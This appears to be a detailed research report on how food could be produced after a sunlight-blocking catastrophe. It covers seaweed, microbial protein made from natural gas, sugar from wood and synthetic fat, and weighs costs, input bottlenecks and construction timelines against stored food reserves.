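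Most of the world's fish may live in the deep sea, where few boats work. One estimate puts them at 10 billion tonnes, which would contain about two years' worth of calories for humanity. Catching enough of them would be difficult, because supplying 10% of the world's calories this way would take over 400 million tonnes of fish a year, more than twice what people now get from wild and farmed fish together. Mussels and oysters could supply perhaps another 7% of the world's food if farmers used all the suitable coast. Both contain omega-3 fats, which many other resilient foods lack, but at $2.50 to $10 for a day's calories they would be expensive as a staple.

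### Seaweed

Seaweed could add more food than fish could. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn, Dingal and colleagues, 2024) used an empirical growth model and climate simulations of nuclear winter to estimate how *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, a red seaweed, would grow across the world's oceans. It found that the seaweed would still grow in tropical seas, and would grow faster after a larger war because the cooling surface water would mix more with the nutrient-rich water below. The water would also shield the seaweed from ultraviolet light.

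Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025), in *Seaweed cultivation*, turned these growth rates into harvests and costs. In their model, farmers stock each hectare with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed, let it grow to 36 tonnes, and harvest. The plants shade each other as they thicken, so growth slows by the factor

exp(−0.513 × (d − 0.4))

where d is the density in kilograms per square metre. Growth runs at about two-thirds of its full speed just after stocking and about a fifth just before harvest. Each harvest yields 24 tonnes above the starting stock, and because seaweed is 89% water, this dries to about 2.6 tonnes. A plot with a growth rate of 15% a day is ready in 29 days and yields about 33 dry tonnes a year. At 5% a day it takes 96 days and yields about 10.

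Jehn and colleagues estimate that seaweed production could reach the equivalent of 45% of human food demand in 9 to 14 months, limited mainly by how fast people could build the farms. Arithmetic supports this. Supplying 10% of the world's calories would take over 15 million hectares, more than 90 times the area farmed in 2015. Because a full plot holds enough seaweed to stock three new ones, the seaweed could multiply 90-fold in a little over four harvests. That is about four months at the faster growth rate, if the existing farms grew the right species. Getting enough ropes, boats and workers would take longer. The cheapest method, which Indonesian farmers use, needs about 2,500 hours of work per hectare each year, so 15 million hectares would employ some 16 million people full time.

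Drying seaweed may be as big a problem as growing it. In a nuclear winter, the air over most of the best seaweed areas would be too humid to dry the crop, so farmers would have to burn fuel. Hinge and colleagues calculate that drying would take about 10 megawatt-hours per dry tonne, nearly four times the energy in the food. Drying enough for 10% of the world's calories would take 350 million tonnes of coal a year, about 4% of what the world mines. They estimate that the world could produce up to 250 million dry tonnes a year for $500 a tonne or less, including drying, mostly in the tropics, with Indonesia, Nigeria and India among the largest producers. At that price a day's calories would cost about 60 cents, so seaweed could be one of the cheapest emergency foods.

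People could eat only a limited amount of seaweed. It contains a lot of fibre, and many people outside East Asia lack the gut bacteria that help to digest it. Its iodine can also harm the thyroid gland in large amounts. Hinge and colleagues think it would be difficult to get much more than 10% of calories from seaweed without extra processing, while ZME Science's *If a nuclear war happened, seaweed could save the last survivors* reports a limit of 15%.

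Supplying even 10% of the emergency ration would require low-iodine seaweed. The recommended upper limit for adults is 600 micrograms of iodine a day, according to *Reducing the High Iodine Content of Saccharina latissima*. A tenth of the ration is 210 kcal, or about 94 grams of dried seaweed, so the seaweed could contain no more than 6.4 milligrams of iodine per kilogram. Some European sugar kelp contains 6,500 milligrams per kilogram, about a thousand times as much. Red seaweeds such as *Gracilaria* usually have far less iodine than kelp, but often still exceed 6.4 milligrams per kilogram. Boiling removes much of the iodine, along with some of the nutrients. But the limit is meant to protect people over a lifetime, and a starving person would be better off exceeding it than going without food.

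The 45% in the study by Jehn and colleagues includes animal feed and biofuel as well as food because of the iodine problem. Cattle and sheep could eat some of the seaweed wet, which would save the cost of drying it.

### Mushrooms and leaf protein

*Feeding Everyone No Matter What* gave mushrooms and leaves a large role. Both now have a small one, mainly because researchers now expect some crops to survive. Growing mushrooms on logs is a slow and expensive way to produce calories if fields can still grow wheat and potatoes.

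Mushrooms grow quickly and almost anywhere, but they are 85 to 95% water, so a person living on fresh ones would have to eat more than seven kilograms a day. The 44 million tonnes grown worldwide in 2021 could meet only about 0.2% of the world's calorie needs. Growing them also takes a lot of labour and energy, and it turns wood into food less efficiently than other methods do. García Martínez and colleagues still include them, mostly for their nutrients. Mushrooms treated with ultraviolet light are a good source of vitamin D, which people would lack if they got little sun.

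To make leaf protein, people crush green leaves, heat or acidify the juice until the protein separates, then press and dry it. Denkenberger and Pearce proposed using the leaves that would die when the sky darkened, as a stopgap while production of other foods scaled up. Gathering leaves from dead forests would probably cost too much, and many leaves contain toxins or substances that block nutrient absorption. Leaf protein also tastes bitter and grassy, and making it on a small scale takes a lot of work.

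The current proposal is to extract protein from leaves that farmers already have, such as those of relocated wheat. A study of Nigeria estimated that leaf protein from crop residues could feed 3.9 to 18.1 million people there, less than a tenth of the population. García Martínez and colleagues regard this estimate as an upper bound until somebody tests the product for toxins.

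## Food made without farming: microbes, wood sugar and synthetic fat

Seaweed, relocated crops and leaf protein all need some sunlight. As long as industry still worked, factories could make food in complete darkness from natural gas, wood or coal, even if a disease had killed every crop.

For each of these foods, Richards calculated the inputs required to supply all the calories Americans need from that food alone, and compared them with what the United States now produces in a year. The test is deliberately crude, and nobody proposes such a diet, but it quickly shows which foods would run short of an input.

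| Food | Inputs needed to supply all American calories, against present US output |
|---|---|
| Microbes fed on natural gas | 16% of the gas, 6% of the electricity |
| Microbes fed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide | 3 times the hydrogen, 2.7 times the captured carbon dioxide |
| Microbes fed on methanol | 23 times the methanol |
| Fungi fed on wood sugar | 1.5 to 2.5 times the wood harvest |
| Wood sugar | 70% of the wood harvest, 5 times the enzymes |
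| Synthetic fat | 8% of the gas, 2.1 times the chlorine |
| Sugar made from carbon dioxide | 34% to 172% of the electricity |
| Algae under lamps | 1.7 times the electricity |
| Crops under lamps | 7 times the electricity |

Only microbes fed on natural gas pass the test easily. The test penalizes foods that need more of a single input, such as chlorine, even though industry might be able to expand production of that input. It also ignores how a mixture of foods would spread demand across different inputs. Richards treats the result as evidence that at least one option exists, not as a plan.

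### Microbes fed on natural gas

Natural gas is about 90% methane. Some bacteria, which grow in swamps and other places where methane seeps out, use it as both fuel and building material. The industry calls the dried cells single-cell protein because they are about 70% protein. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, describe how a plant could make them for people:

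1. Operators feed natural gas, oxygen, ammonia and minerals into a tank of water that contains the bacteria. The oxygen comes from a separate unit that cools air until it turns liquid.
2. The bacteria multiply. The process runs continuously, so fresh ingredients go in as the broth flows out. Methane and oxygen can explode when mixed, and the space above the liquid needs particular care.
3. Heating the broth briefly to 60–70 °C activates enzymes in the cells that break down their RNA. The fragments leak out into the water.
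4. Centrifuges spin out most of the water, because only 1 to 3% of the broth is cells.
5. A machine breaks the cells open, which makes them easier to digest.
6. A spray dryer turns the remaining paste into a powder that keeps for a long time.

The bacteria turn about half of the methane's carbon into new cells and release the rest as carbon dioxide:

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

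The simplified chemical formula for a dry cell is CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂. Making a kilogram of dry cells takes 1.25 kg of methane, 3.6 kg of oxygen and 0.14 kg of ammonia. Some gas passes through the tank unused, and Unibio, a producer of the powder, uses about 1.5 kg of natural gas per kilogram.

Producers can skip the heating step for animal feed but not for human food, because DNA and RNA make up 8 to 12% of the dry cells and the human body turns them into uric acid, which can cause gout and kidney stones. Adults should eat no more than 4 grams of these nucleic acids a day, the amount in 234 kcal of untreated powder. García Martínez and colleagues assume that treatment would lower the content to 2%. Someone who ate about 90 grams of powder a day for the protein would then get less than 2 grams of nucleic acids. Living on the powder alone would take about 530 grams a day and provide more than 10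 grams, so the content would have to be below 0.8% to stay within the limit. Unibio claims to reach less than 1%.

Each kilogram of powder takes 31 to 42 kWh in total, most of it in the gas that the bacteria consume. Drying is the next largest use. The centrifuges leave about 4 kg of water for each kilogram of cells, and evaporating it takes 5.8 kWh, compared with 1.6 kWh for running the tank and about the same for making the oxygen.

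García Martínez and colleagues put the powder's energy content at 22 megajoules (about 5,260 kcal) per kilogram. That is close to the heat released by burning it, but people get less energy from protein than burning releases. Richards uses Unibio's figure for food energy, about 3,980 kcal per kilogram. If Unibio's figure is right, the methane study overstates by about a third how many people a given amount of powder would supply with calories. Its protein estimates are unaffected.

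The American example starts from the same arithmetic as the estimates of food reserves:

332 million people × 2,100 kcal × 365 days = 254 trillion kcal a year

254 trillion kcal ÷ 3,980 kcal per kg = 64 million tonnes of powder

If people wasted 13%, the United States would have to make about 73 million tonnes a year. Richards's model plant makes just over 104,000 tonnes a year, so the country would need 704 of them. They would use about 16% of its natural gas, including the gas that runs the plants, and 6% of its electricity. Over half of that electricity would go to chillers, because the bacteria give off a lot of heat. American gas reserves could supply the plants for more than 500 years.

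Other inputs would be scarcer. The plants would contain 1.4 million tonnes of stainless steel, about half of what the United States makes in a year. The country mines too little of the nickel and chromium needed, but it could recycle enough old steel. The bacteria would also need 16.4 million tonnes of ammonia a year, and the United States now makes 5.2 million. Counting every kind of nitrogen fertiliser, it makes enough for about 93% of the powder, and farmers would no longer be using any of it. Bacteria with less protein would need less nitrogen.

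### What the plants would cost

Richards gives two different capital costs per tonne of yearly capacity. The main calculation uses an estimate of $752 million per plant from Synonym Bio, a company that helps to finance and develop biological factories. Each plant would make 104,000 tonnes a year, so this is about $7,200 per tonne, and 704 plants would cost $530 billion, or 1.9% of American GDP. A passage that compares the powder with wood sugar gives $5,271 per tonne, which would make the total about $390 billion. The lower number does not fit the rest of the calculation and may be left over from an earlier estimate, so $7,200 is the better figure.

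García Martínez and colleagues estimate only $3,300 a tonne, or $4,800 if crews worked around the clock. They took Unibio's projection for its own plant and added the cost of oxygen equipment. Synonym Bio priced each machine from suppliers' quotes or its own database, then used standard ratios to add piping, wiring and buildings. This method has usually come within 30% of the real cost. Suppliers' prices are probably better evidence than a company's projection for its own technology. But neither team could check its estimate against actual costs, because nobody had yet built a methane plant of this size.

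Running the American plants would cost about $130 billion a year, or $1.07 per person per day. For a world market in a catastrophe, the methane study estimates a retail cost of $3 to $5 per kilogram, assuming each plant has only six years to recover its cost. Using Unibio's figure for the powder's energy content, a full day's calories would cost $1.60 to $2.70. That is several times the cost of the same calories from dried seaweed, but the powder contains far more protein.

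The rest of the world has less gas per person than the United States. Supplying all of humanity's calories this way could take up to 97% of the world's natural gas and 110% of its ammonia. It could need more gas than the world now produces if the powder contains as little food energy as Unibio reports. Supplying only protein, at 60 grams per person per day, would take 12 to 25% of the gas. García Martínez and colleagues recommend using the method only for protein, because other foods could provide calories sooner.

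Oil producers already extract 56 to 100% of the gas that could be needed to make the world's protein. Each year they burn off or vent about 150 billion cubic metres because it isn't worth piping anywhere, and pump another 450 billion back into their wells. Factories would have to be near the oil fields to use this gas, though, and many of those fields are remote.

### Other diets for microbes

Other bacteria can live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Factories can make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity or by reacting natural gas with steam. Richards finds that the natural gas route would take about 12% of American gas, almost the same share as feeding gas directly to methane-eating bacteria. The country would also have to build hydrogen plants and capture much more carbon dioxide. Splitting water would take about 41% of American electricity, so this route makes most sense for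 a country with plenty of power and little gas.

Methanol is a liquid, which makes it easier to handle and mix than a gas. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) made bacterial protein from it in the 1980s. Each kilogram of protein takes almost 1.8 kg of methanol, so feeding the United States this way would take 131 million tonnes of methanol a year, but the country makes only 5.7 million.

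Fungi can grow on sugar. Quorn, a meat substitute that people have eaten for decades, is made from such a fungus, treated to make its nucleic acid content low enough for everyday use. But in a famine, people could eat the sugar themselves. A kilogram of sugar yields 0.3 to 0.5 kg of dried fungus, so half or more of the calories are lost. Richards estimates that the factories needed to feed the country on fungi grown on wood sugar would cost 1.3 to 2.6 times as much to build as those needed to feed it on methane protein. Small amounts would still be useful, because the fungus contains omega-3 fat, which methane-eating bacteria seem to lack.

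### Sugar from wood

Wood consists mainly of three substances. Cellulose is a long chain of glucose, the same sugar that makes up starch, but people have no enzyme that can break its links. Hemicellulose is a shorter, branched chain of several sugars. Lignin surrounds both and stiffens the wood.

A sugar factory first cooks chipped wood with chemicals to loosen this structure and expose the cellulose. It then adds cellulase, a group of enzymes that fungi produce, or uses strong acid. Either one splits the chain, and a molecule of water joins at each break:

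(C₆H₁₀O₅)ₙ + n H₂O → n C₆H₁₂O₆

Finally, the factory filters out the lignin, removes the chemicals and evaporates the water. A tonne of dry wood yields 360 to 500 kg of sugar. Richards uses the lower yield and 3,300 kcal per kilogram of sugar, which is less than table sugar provides because people get less energy from some of the sugars in hemicellulose. One person's daily ration would be about 640 grams of sugar, made from 1.8 kg of dry wood.

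The enzymes that turn wood into sugar would be harder to obtain than the wood. Supplying all American calories this way would take about 2.1 million tonnes of cellulase a year, and Richards estimates from market data that the country makes about 0.4 million. Factories could make more by growing the right microbes on sugar, but this would use nearly a fifth of the sugar they produced. Using acid instead would take about a tonne for each tonne of sugar, and the total would be more than three times the sulphuric acid that the United States makes.

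Pulp and paper factories already have 84% of the components needed to make sugar from wood, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Eating Trees May Not Be Only for Beavers*. Pulp mills use heat and chemicals to isolate cellulose for paper, which NARA's *Wood to alcohol conversion technology suitable for a pulp mill retrofit* (2015) describes as similar to the first stage of making sugar. NARA, an American research alliance on jet fuel from wood, proposed converting mills because a new refinery would cost more than $850 million and because mills already have wood supplies, storage and permits.

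Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*, studied how the world could convert such plants after a loss of sunlight. Richards applied their estimates to American industry:

| Plants converted | Sugar per year (million tonnes) | Cost per tonne of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Maize ethanol plants | 22.6 | $690 |
| Pulp and paper mills | 5.9 | $290 |
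| Breweries | 3.7 | $1,475 |
| All | 32.3 | $710 |

Ethanol plants would provide 70% of the sugar. They would probably be idle, since people would be eating the maize. The wood needed would be well under half of the present American wood harvest.

Richards states that 32.3 million tonnes of wood sugar would meet about 52% of American calorie needs before waste. That looks too high because it implies about 4,100 kcal per kilogram, while Richards gives 3,300 for wood sugar. At 3,300, the share would be 42%, or 36% after 13% waste. Richards also doubts that every factory could switch, and counts on only about three months' worth of food from this source.

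The conversion costs are uncertain too. A separate model of turning a pulp mill into an ethanol plant implies about $1,950 per tonne of sugar capacity, nearly seven times the table's figure for pulp mills, though still far below the $7,200 for methane protein. New sugar factories would cost roughly $1,700 to $2,500 a tonne.

Operating costs depend on the raw material. In *Cost of Deconstruction Depots for Diversified, Waste-Based Lignocellulosic Sugars Using Distillable Solvents*, Lewis, Dou and colleagues assessed 22 kinds of wood, grass and food waste with one solvent and estimated that the sugar would cost $1.30 to $6.10 per kilogram. At those prices, a day's calories would cost $0.80 to $3.90.

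Sugar provides calories and nothing else, so the rest of the diet has to contain all the protein, fat and vitamins. If sugar supplies a share *s* of the calories, then

fat in the diet = fat in 2,100 kcal of the other food × (1 − *s*)

Methane protein contains 52.9 grams of fat in 2,100 kcal. Richards assumes people need at least 35 grams a day, so in a diet of methane protein and sugar, sugar can supply at most 34% of the calories (1 − 35/52.9). For a diet of stored maize, soybeans and wheat, Richards gives a limit of about 45%, but assumes a minimum of only 23 grams of fat. With 35 grams, the limit would be 19%, so the amount of sugar people could live on depends heavily on which minimum is right. Americans already get about 15% of their calories from refined sugar, and the Hadza, an African people who eat a lot of honey, can get up to 30% from sugar.

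### Fat from coal and gas

A fat molecule consists of three fatty acids, which are long chains of carbon, attached to a small molecule called glycerol. Chemists can make fat without any living thing. They turn coal or natural gas into a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then pass it over a metal catalyst that links the carbon atoms into wax. This is the Fischer–Tropsch process. Reacting the wax with oxygen produces fatty acids, which combine with glycerol:

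glycerol + 3 fatty acids → fat + 3 water

UC Irvine researchers call fats the simplest nutrients to synthesise this way. Sugars and amino acids come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the body can generally use only one, but ordinary chemical synthesis tends to produce both. Fatty acids don't have these two forms, and soap-makers have long worked with them on a large scale.

Germany made "coal butter" this way during the Second World War, and some soldiers reportedly ate as much as 700 kcal of it a day, a third of the emergency ration. The process was wasteful. At the yields in an old NASA report, all the coal mined in the United States would make only 24 to 65% of the country's calories. Savor, a company that makes synthetic fat, claims much better yields. At those yields, making all the country's calories would take about 22% of its coal production or 8% of its gas production.

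Glycerol is the main bottleneck in making synthetic fat. Each kilogram of fat takes about 0.15 kg of glycerol, and all American glycerol is a by-product of biodiesel, which comes from crops. Without crops, factories would have to make glycerol from propylene, a petrochemical, and chlorine. The country has enough propylene, but making enough glycerol for synthetic fat to supply all American calories would take 2.1 times its present chlorine output. The country also has few Fischer–Tropsch plants.

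This bottleneck matters much less at the scale people would need. If synthetic fat supplied 15% of calories, a common dietary minimum for fat, the glycerol would take about a third of the chlorine. Richards rules out synthetic fat quickly becoming a main source of calories but thinks some production is plausible. The fat would complement sugar and protein powder, which contain little of it.

### Why food from electricity falls short

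Another idea is to make sugar from carbon dioxide. An electric current turns carbon dioxide and water into formaldehyde, a toxic one-carbon chemical. Calcium hydroxide then helps the formaldehyde molecules join into sugars. Chemists have done this only on an experimental scale.

Any such method needs electricity equal to the energy in the food divided by the efficiency of the process. Americans need about 296 terawatt-hours (TWh) of food energy a year, and the country generates about 4,300 TWh of electricity. At 20% efficiency, the highest that researchers think achievable, supplying all that food energy as sugar would take 34% of the electricity. At a more realistic 4%, it would take 172%. One study also found that less than 3% of the carbon dioxide ended up in glycolaldehyde, a substance that the sugar-making reaction needs. At that rate, the process would use over half of the carbon dioxide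 that the United States emits.

Crops under lamps do much worse. In a study of an ideal indoor wheat farm, each kilogram of dry grain took 393 kWh, about a hundred times the energy in the grain. A person eating 2,100 kcal a day would need about 250 kWh of electricity daily, while the United States generates about 35 kWh per person per day. Richards's factor of seven comes from this comparison and leaves out the power for cooling and pumps. Sunlit sealed greenhouses with fans and dehumidifiers would still take more electricity than the country produces, unlike the simple plastic ones that might work in the tropics.

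Algae come closest to being workable because they use light three to four times as efficiently as most crops. Growing them in clear outdoor tubes would take less than 20% of American electricity. But the tubes would need at least twice the country's yearly output of polyethylene, or about 39 times its output of glass, and the algae would need 2 to 35 times its output of potassium. Richards excludes algae for now but says they might be a better choice than methane protein in some disasters because the equipment is simpler.

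Chemical synthesis alone is weakest at producing protein. Of the nine amino acids that people must get from food, industry makes only methionine without microbes. *Food Without Agriculture* (García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger, 2024) concludes that non-agricultural methods can produce all the essential amino acids and vitamins, but it counts fermentation as well as chemical synthesis.

### What companies have built and sold

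Large factories have made microbial protein before. ICI's plant, which fed microbes on methanol, could make up to 75,000 tonnes a year, and some Soviet plants, which used wax from petroleum, had a capacity of around 100,000 tonnes. ICI intended its protein for animal feed and stopped production when economic conditions changed. *Microbes*, a review of microbial foods, dates the first industrial production of protein from microbes fed on methane to the 1970s, also for feed. A Norwegian plant later made this protein for fish and livestock, with a capacity of about 10,000 tonnes a year, and closed in 2006.

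Protein made from methane has been close to commercial success for a long time. Ritala, Häkkinen and colleagues (2017), in *Single Cell Protein*, wrote that the use of methane was reaching commercial scale, and five years later García Martínez and colleagues still placed it on the verge of large-scale commercialisation. The likely reason for the delay is price. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that methane protein would cost $770 to $1,840 a tonne to make in normal times, while soybean meal usually sells for $300 to $500 a tonne and fishmeal often costs well over $1,000. Consistent with these prices, *Advancements in the production of value-added products via methane biotransformation by methanotrophs* describes a product used mainly in fish feed, under the brand names FeedKind (Calysta) and UniProtein (Unibio).

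Calysta and the feed company Adisseo finished a plant in Chongqing, China, in 2022 that can make 20,000 tonnes of the powder a year. If it ran at full capacity and treated the powder for human use, it could supply all the calories needed by about 100,000 people, or the minimum protein needed by about half a million. The United States would need more than 3,600 plants of that size to get all its calories from the powder.

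Bacteria fed on hydrogen are further along in gaining approval as human food than those fed on methane. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, won permission to sell its powder in Singapore in 2022. In 2024 it opened a factory near Helsinki that can make about 160 tonnes a year, enough to feed fewer than 800 people. All four of the main methane protein companies have shown interest in the human market, but in 2022 García Martínez and colleagues found no public study of how well people absorb the protein. Tests on fish suggest that it digests well.

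Wood sugar and synthetic fat are at an earlier stage. The companies Comet Bio and Rematix are working on edible sugar from crop residues, and some American factories already make food-grade sugar from plant fibre. Savor began supplying its synthetic butter to a few restaurants and bakeries in 2025.

Even a small feed industry would be useful in a catastrophe, because its plants would already have trained staff and living cultures of the bacteria. Adding the heating step would turn their output into human food. García Martínez and colleagues calculate that a plant making about 100,000 tonnes a year could meet the minimum protein needs of up to 2.6 million people.

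## Could the factories be built before reserves ran out?

If every American crop died in September and the country could not trade, it would have about 22 months of food. To replace farming with microbes fed on natural gas, the country would have to design, build and start nearly all of Richards's 704 factories before that food ran out.

### How long one plant takes

Engineers can estimate construction time from a factory's cost, because expensive factories usually take longer to build. For a plant costing about $750 million, a formula for general industrial buildings gives 16 months and one for chemical plants gives 24. Both formulas are based on factories simpler than a gas fermentation plant.

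Richards therefore worked with Synonym Bio, the company that priced the plants, on a detailed schedule. Synonym asked American manufacturers how long they would take to deliver each major machine, then added time for permits, buying the site, building, testing and gradually raising output. The schedule came to almost 50 months for the first plant and about 42 for later plants, whose builders could learn from it. Richards estimated that emergency measures would cut these times to 28.8 and 22.4 months.

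| Estimate | Months to full production | With 22 months of food | With 26 months (extra fishing and wood sugar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for industrial buildings | 16 | 6 to spare | 10 to spare |
| Formula for chemical plants | 24 | 2 short | 2 to spare |
| Engineering schedule, first plant | almost 50 | 28 short | 24 short |
| Engineering schedule, repeat plant | 42 | 20 short | 16 short |
| Emergency schedule, first plant | 28.8 | 7 short | 3 short |
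| Emergency schedule, repeat plant | 22.4 | just short | 4 to spare |

The much larger December stocks would outlast even the slowest schedule.

### What an emergency could speed up

Richards estimated how much each emergency measure would save if everything else stayed the same, and how much they would save together.

| Measure | Months saved, first plant | Months saved, repeat plant |
|---|---|---|
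| No permits | 0 | 0.7 |
| Site selection and negotiations cut by two-thirds | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Engineering time cut by a quarter | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delivery time of the slowest equipment halved | 0 | 0 |
| Construction time cut by two-thirds | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Testing time halved | 0 | 1.1 |
| Faster rise to full output | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| All measures together | 20.7 | 19.6 |

For the first plant, the savings from each measure alone add up to only 9 months, but the measures together save 20.7 because many jobs run side by side. Suppose a building takes 20 months and its spray dryer, ordered when construction starts, takes 18 to arrive. Finishing the building in 7 months would save only 2, because the crew would still have to wait for the dryer. Halving the delivery time alone would save nothing, but doing both would cut the total from 20 months to 9.

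The emergency schedules are fragile because a single step that can't be shortened could cancel most of the time saved. The measures Richards considers most dependable are waiving permits, negotiating faster and raising output more quickly. Together they save only about 5 months, so the first plant would still take about 45 months and a repeat plant about 37. The remaining savings depend on faster engineering, delivery, construction and testing. Richards calls the assumption that delivery time can be halved a placeholder, and expects some of the assumptions to be unrealistic if hundreds of plants are built at once.

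Working around the clock would speed up construction. Work would continue for 168 hours a week instead of 40, but each hour of shift work achieves about a quarter less, so construction would take 40 ÷ (168 × 0.75), or 32%, of the normal time. Each site would need about four crews instead of one, and each plant would take a third more hours of labor. That would be worthwhile for one urgent plant, but not if the country ran short of welders and electricians.

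García Martínez and colleagues give a much shorter time in their 2022 study of methane protein. They estimate that construction would take 87 weeks at normal speed and 27 weeks around the clock, and that a plant could reach full production in about 13 months. Their estimate comes from a formula based on the cost of past factories, and they allow only four weeks for everything before construction starts. Synonym's schedule is probably the better guide because it includes the time suppliers would need.

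The one recent plant of this kind began production nearly 28 months after its site was announced. Calysta's *FeedKind® Aquafeed Project with Calysseo settled in Chongqing* (2020) announced the site at the end of June 2020, and Adisseo's *New era of food security beckons* (2022) announced the start of production in October 2022. The plant has a fifth of the capacity of the ones Richards modelled, but its builders worked during a pandemic and without the urgency of a famine. According to Fish Farming Expert's *Work started on 20,000-tonne gas-to-aquafeed plant*, the owners planned later phases that would bring it to 100,000 tonnes.

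The Chongqing plant has not yet reached its initial capacity of 20,000 tonnes a year. Adisseo's *Q3 2025* (2025), a financial report, describes the plant as temporarily shut until technical upgrades allow it to reach that capacity. Protein Production Technology reports that Adisseo then declined to renew a loan to the joint venture that fell due in June 2026. Reaching full output faster is one of the largest time savings in Richards's emergency schedule, and the Chongqing plant ran into trouble at that step. If 704 plants shared a design with a similar fault, they would all have the same trouble at the same time.

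### Hundreds of plants at once

The equipment for all 704 plants would cost about $117 billion, a third of what American makers of fabricated metal products sell in a year. But a few of the machines would be much harder to get. The spray dryers would cost $30 billion, 16 times the yearly sales of American spray dryer makers. The chillers would cost $20 billion, more than 60 times the yearly sales of American chiller makers. Two experts also warned Richards that sensors for temperature, oxygen and methane could be scarce, because the United States imports much of its electrical equipment.

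The tanks would cost twice the annual sales of American makers of heavy metal tanks, but that comparison can exaggerate the shortage because stainless steel is expensive. The tanks would contain only about a third of the steel that those firms already use. García Martínez and colleagues also suggest ways around the bottlenecks, such as using heat-loving bacteria, which would need less cooling. Cheese powder and fertiliser factories together produce more powder than it would take to supply the world's protein, so their dryers and buildings might be useful, although the equipment may be too specialised to convert.

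Builders would face less extreme demands. The construction work would cost $179 billion, about 39% of a year's revenue for American non-residential construction firms. Installing the instruments would take about a year's work from the firms that do this now, and the buildings would take slightly more than a year's work from industrial plant builders.

García Martínez and colleagues assume that companies worldwide could spend $489 billion a year on protein factories, which is what the chemical, power, paper and similar industries now invest. With construction around the clock, the factories could supply 7 to 11% of the world's protein needs after one year and all of them in 2.5 to 4.5 years. Supplying all the world's calories would take about ten years. In 2015, Denkenberger and Pearce had estimated six months, based on growth rates.

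These figures depend heavily on the price of a plant. At Synonym's price, which is more than twice as high, the same yearly budget would build fewer than half as many plants, and the world's budget for a year would not quite pay for the 704 American ones. However, the world spends about $12 trillion a year on construction. García Martínez and colleagues calculate that if all construction workers and firms could switch to building protein plants, the plants could supply everyone's calories in just over a year. Building enough plants could therefore take one year or ten, depending on how easily industry can change what it makes.

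### Has industry ever switched this fast?

Richards takes some encouragement from the Second World War. In 1940 the American military ordered $9.2 billion of warplanes from carmakers, who, according to Richards, delivered them within a year. Richards puts the order at 0.7% of GDP, but American GDP was then about $100 billion, so it would have been about 9%. The food factories would cost 1.9% of GDP, a much smaller share. Delivery within a year is harder to believe. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, and the plant did not reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. A similar delay would last far longer than 22 months of food.

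During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Ford parts plant with no experience of medical equipment made 50,000 ventilators in five months. At that rate, the dollar value of its yearly output would have been about 73% of normal, though GE HealthCare helped and emergency prices may have inflated the figure. Ventilators are also much smaller than the equipment a protein plant needs. Each cost about $6,700 and workers could assemble them in an existing building, while the spray dryers for one protein plant would cost about $43 million.

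Vaccine production is a closer match, because it also uses fermentation tanks, filters and specialised supplies. Fortune (2021) reported that the American government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to give vaccine makers priority for raw materials and spare parts. But one vaccine maker told the GAO, the US government's audit office, that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. Priority rules help a few factories by making other customers wait, so they would help much less if 704 plants with equal priority all needed the same chillers.

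### When the food would run out

The plants would not all open on the same day. As an illustration, suppose they opened at a steady rate between month 18 and month 30. Reserves would have to supply everything for the first 18 months, and on average half of the food for the next 12:

18 + (12 ÷ 2) = 24 months of full rations

A September stock of 22 months would fall two months short. Extra fishing could add about one month of food and wood sugar about three, for a total of 26 months, which would be enough. Richards's strictest version excludes both, so the shortfall would remain.

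If food fell two months short, Americans could ration it from the start rather than starve at the end. By month 30 the factories would have made six months' worth of food, so there would be 28 months of rations to spread over 30 months. That is about 1,960 kcal a day, which would leave people hungry. If the plants opened a year later, between months 30 and 42, the same calculation gives 1,400 kcal a day for three and a half years, and many people would die in the famine.

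### Other countries

Most large countries have less food and less industry than the United States. If all farming ended and trade stopped, food stores in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria would run out long before even the 13-month plant was ready. Richards roughly guessed the chance that each of the fifteen best-placed countries could replace farming on its own before its food ran out. The table lists nine of them, with stocks as they stand just before harvest.

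| Country | Months of stored food | Most promising foods | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.5 | Wood sugar and fungi grown on it | 45% |
| Canada | 53 | Wood sugar and fungi grown on it | 45% |
| Finland | 30 | Wood sugar and fungi grown on it | 20% |
| Australia | 19 | Synthetic fat | 20% |
| Norway | 14 | Microbes, synthetic fat or wood sugar | 20% |
| Kazakhstan | 61 | Synthetic fat | 15% |
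| China | 20 | Microbes or algae | 10% |
| Qatar | 12.5 | Microbes or synthetic fat | 10% |
| Russia | 9 | Synthetic fat or wood sugar | 5% |

For the United States, Richards gave microbes, synthetic fat and algae a 30% chance each and foods made from wood 35%. Richards reduced each chance by 35% for unforeseen technical problems, worked out the probability that at least one method would succeed, and took off another 25% in case institutions failed:

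(1 − 0.805 × 0.805 × 0.805 × 0.7725) × 0.75 = 0.45

This treats the four methods as independent, but they would compete for the same builders and have the same deadline. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 17%.

The stock figures are also uncertain. Indonesia has 20 months of food according to FAO data, but about 4 according to US Department of Agriculture (USDA) data. Brazil has 6 months according to FAO and 13 according to USDA, partly because FAO records no soybean stocks for Brazil, the world's largest soybean producer.

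Trade could help countries that have different shortages. Qatar could feed itself on microbes using less than 1% of its natural gas, and Norway using under 2%, but both have little more than a year of food. A country with plenty of grain could feed them while they built their factories, but its own reserves would then run out sooner.

### What preparation would buy

A working plant to copy would save the most time. Richards's emergency schedule is 28.8 months without one and 22.4 months with one, so the experience of building one plant could let all the others be finished 6.4 months sooner. The plant's output would matter much less, because it could feed only about 470,000 Americans. If 35 plants, or 5% of the total, were already running, they would save a little over one month of reserves in two years.

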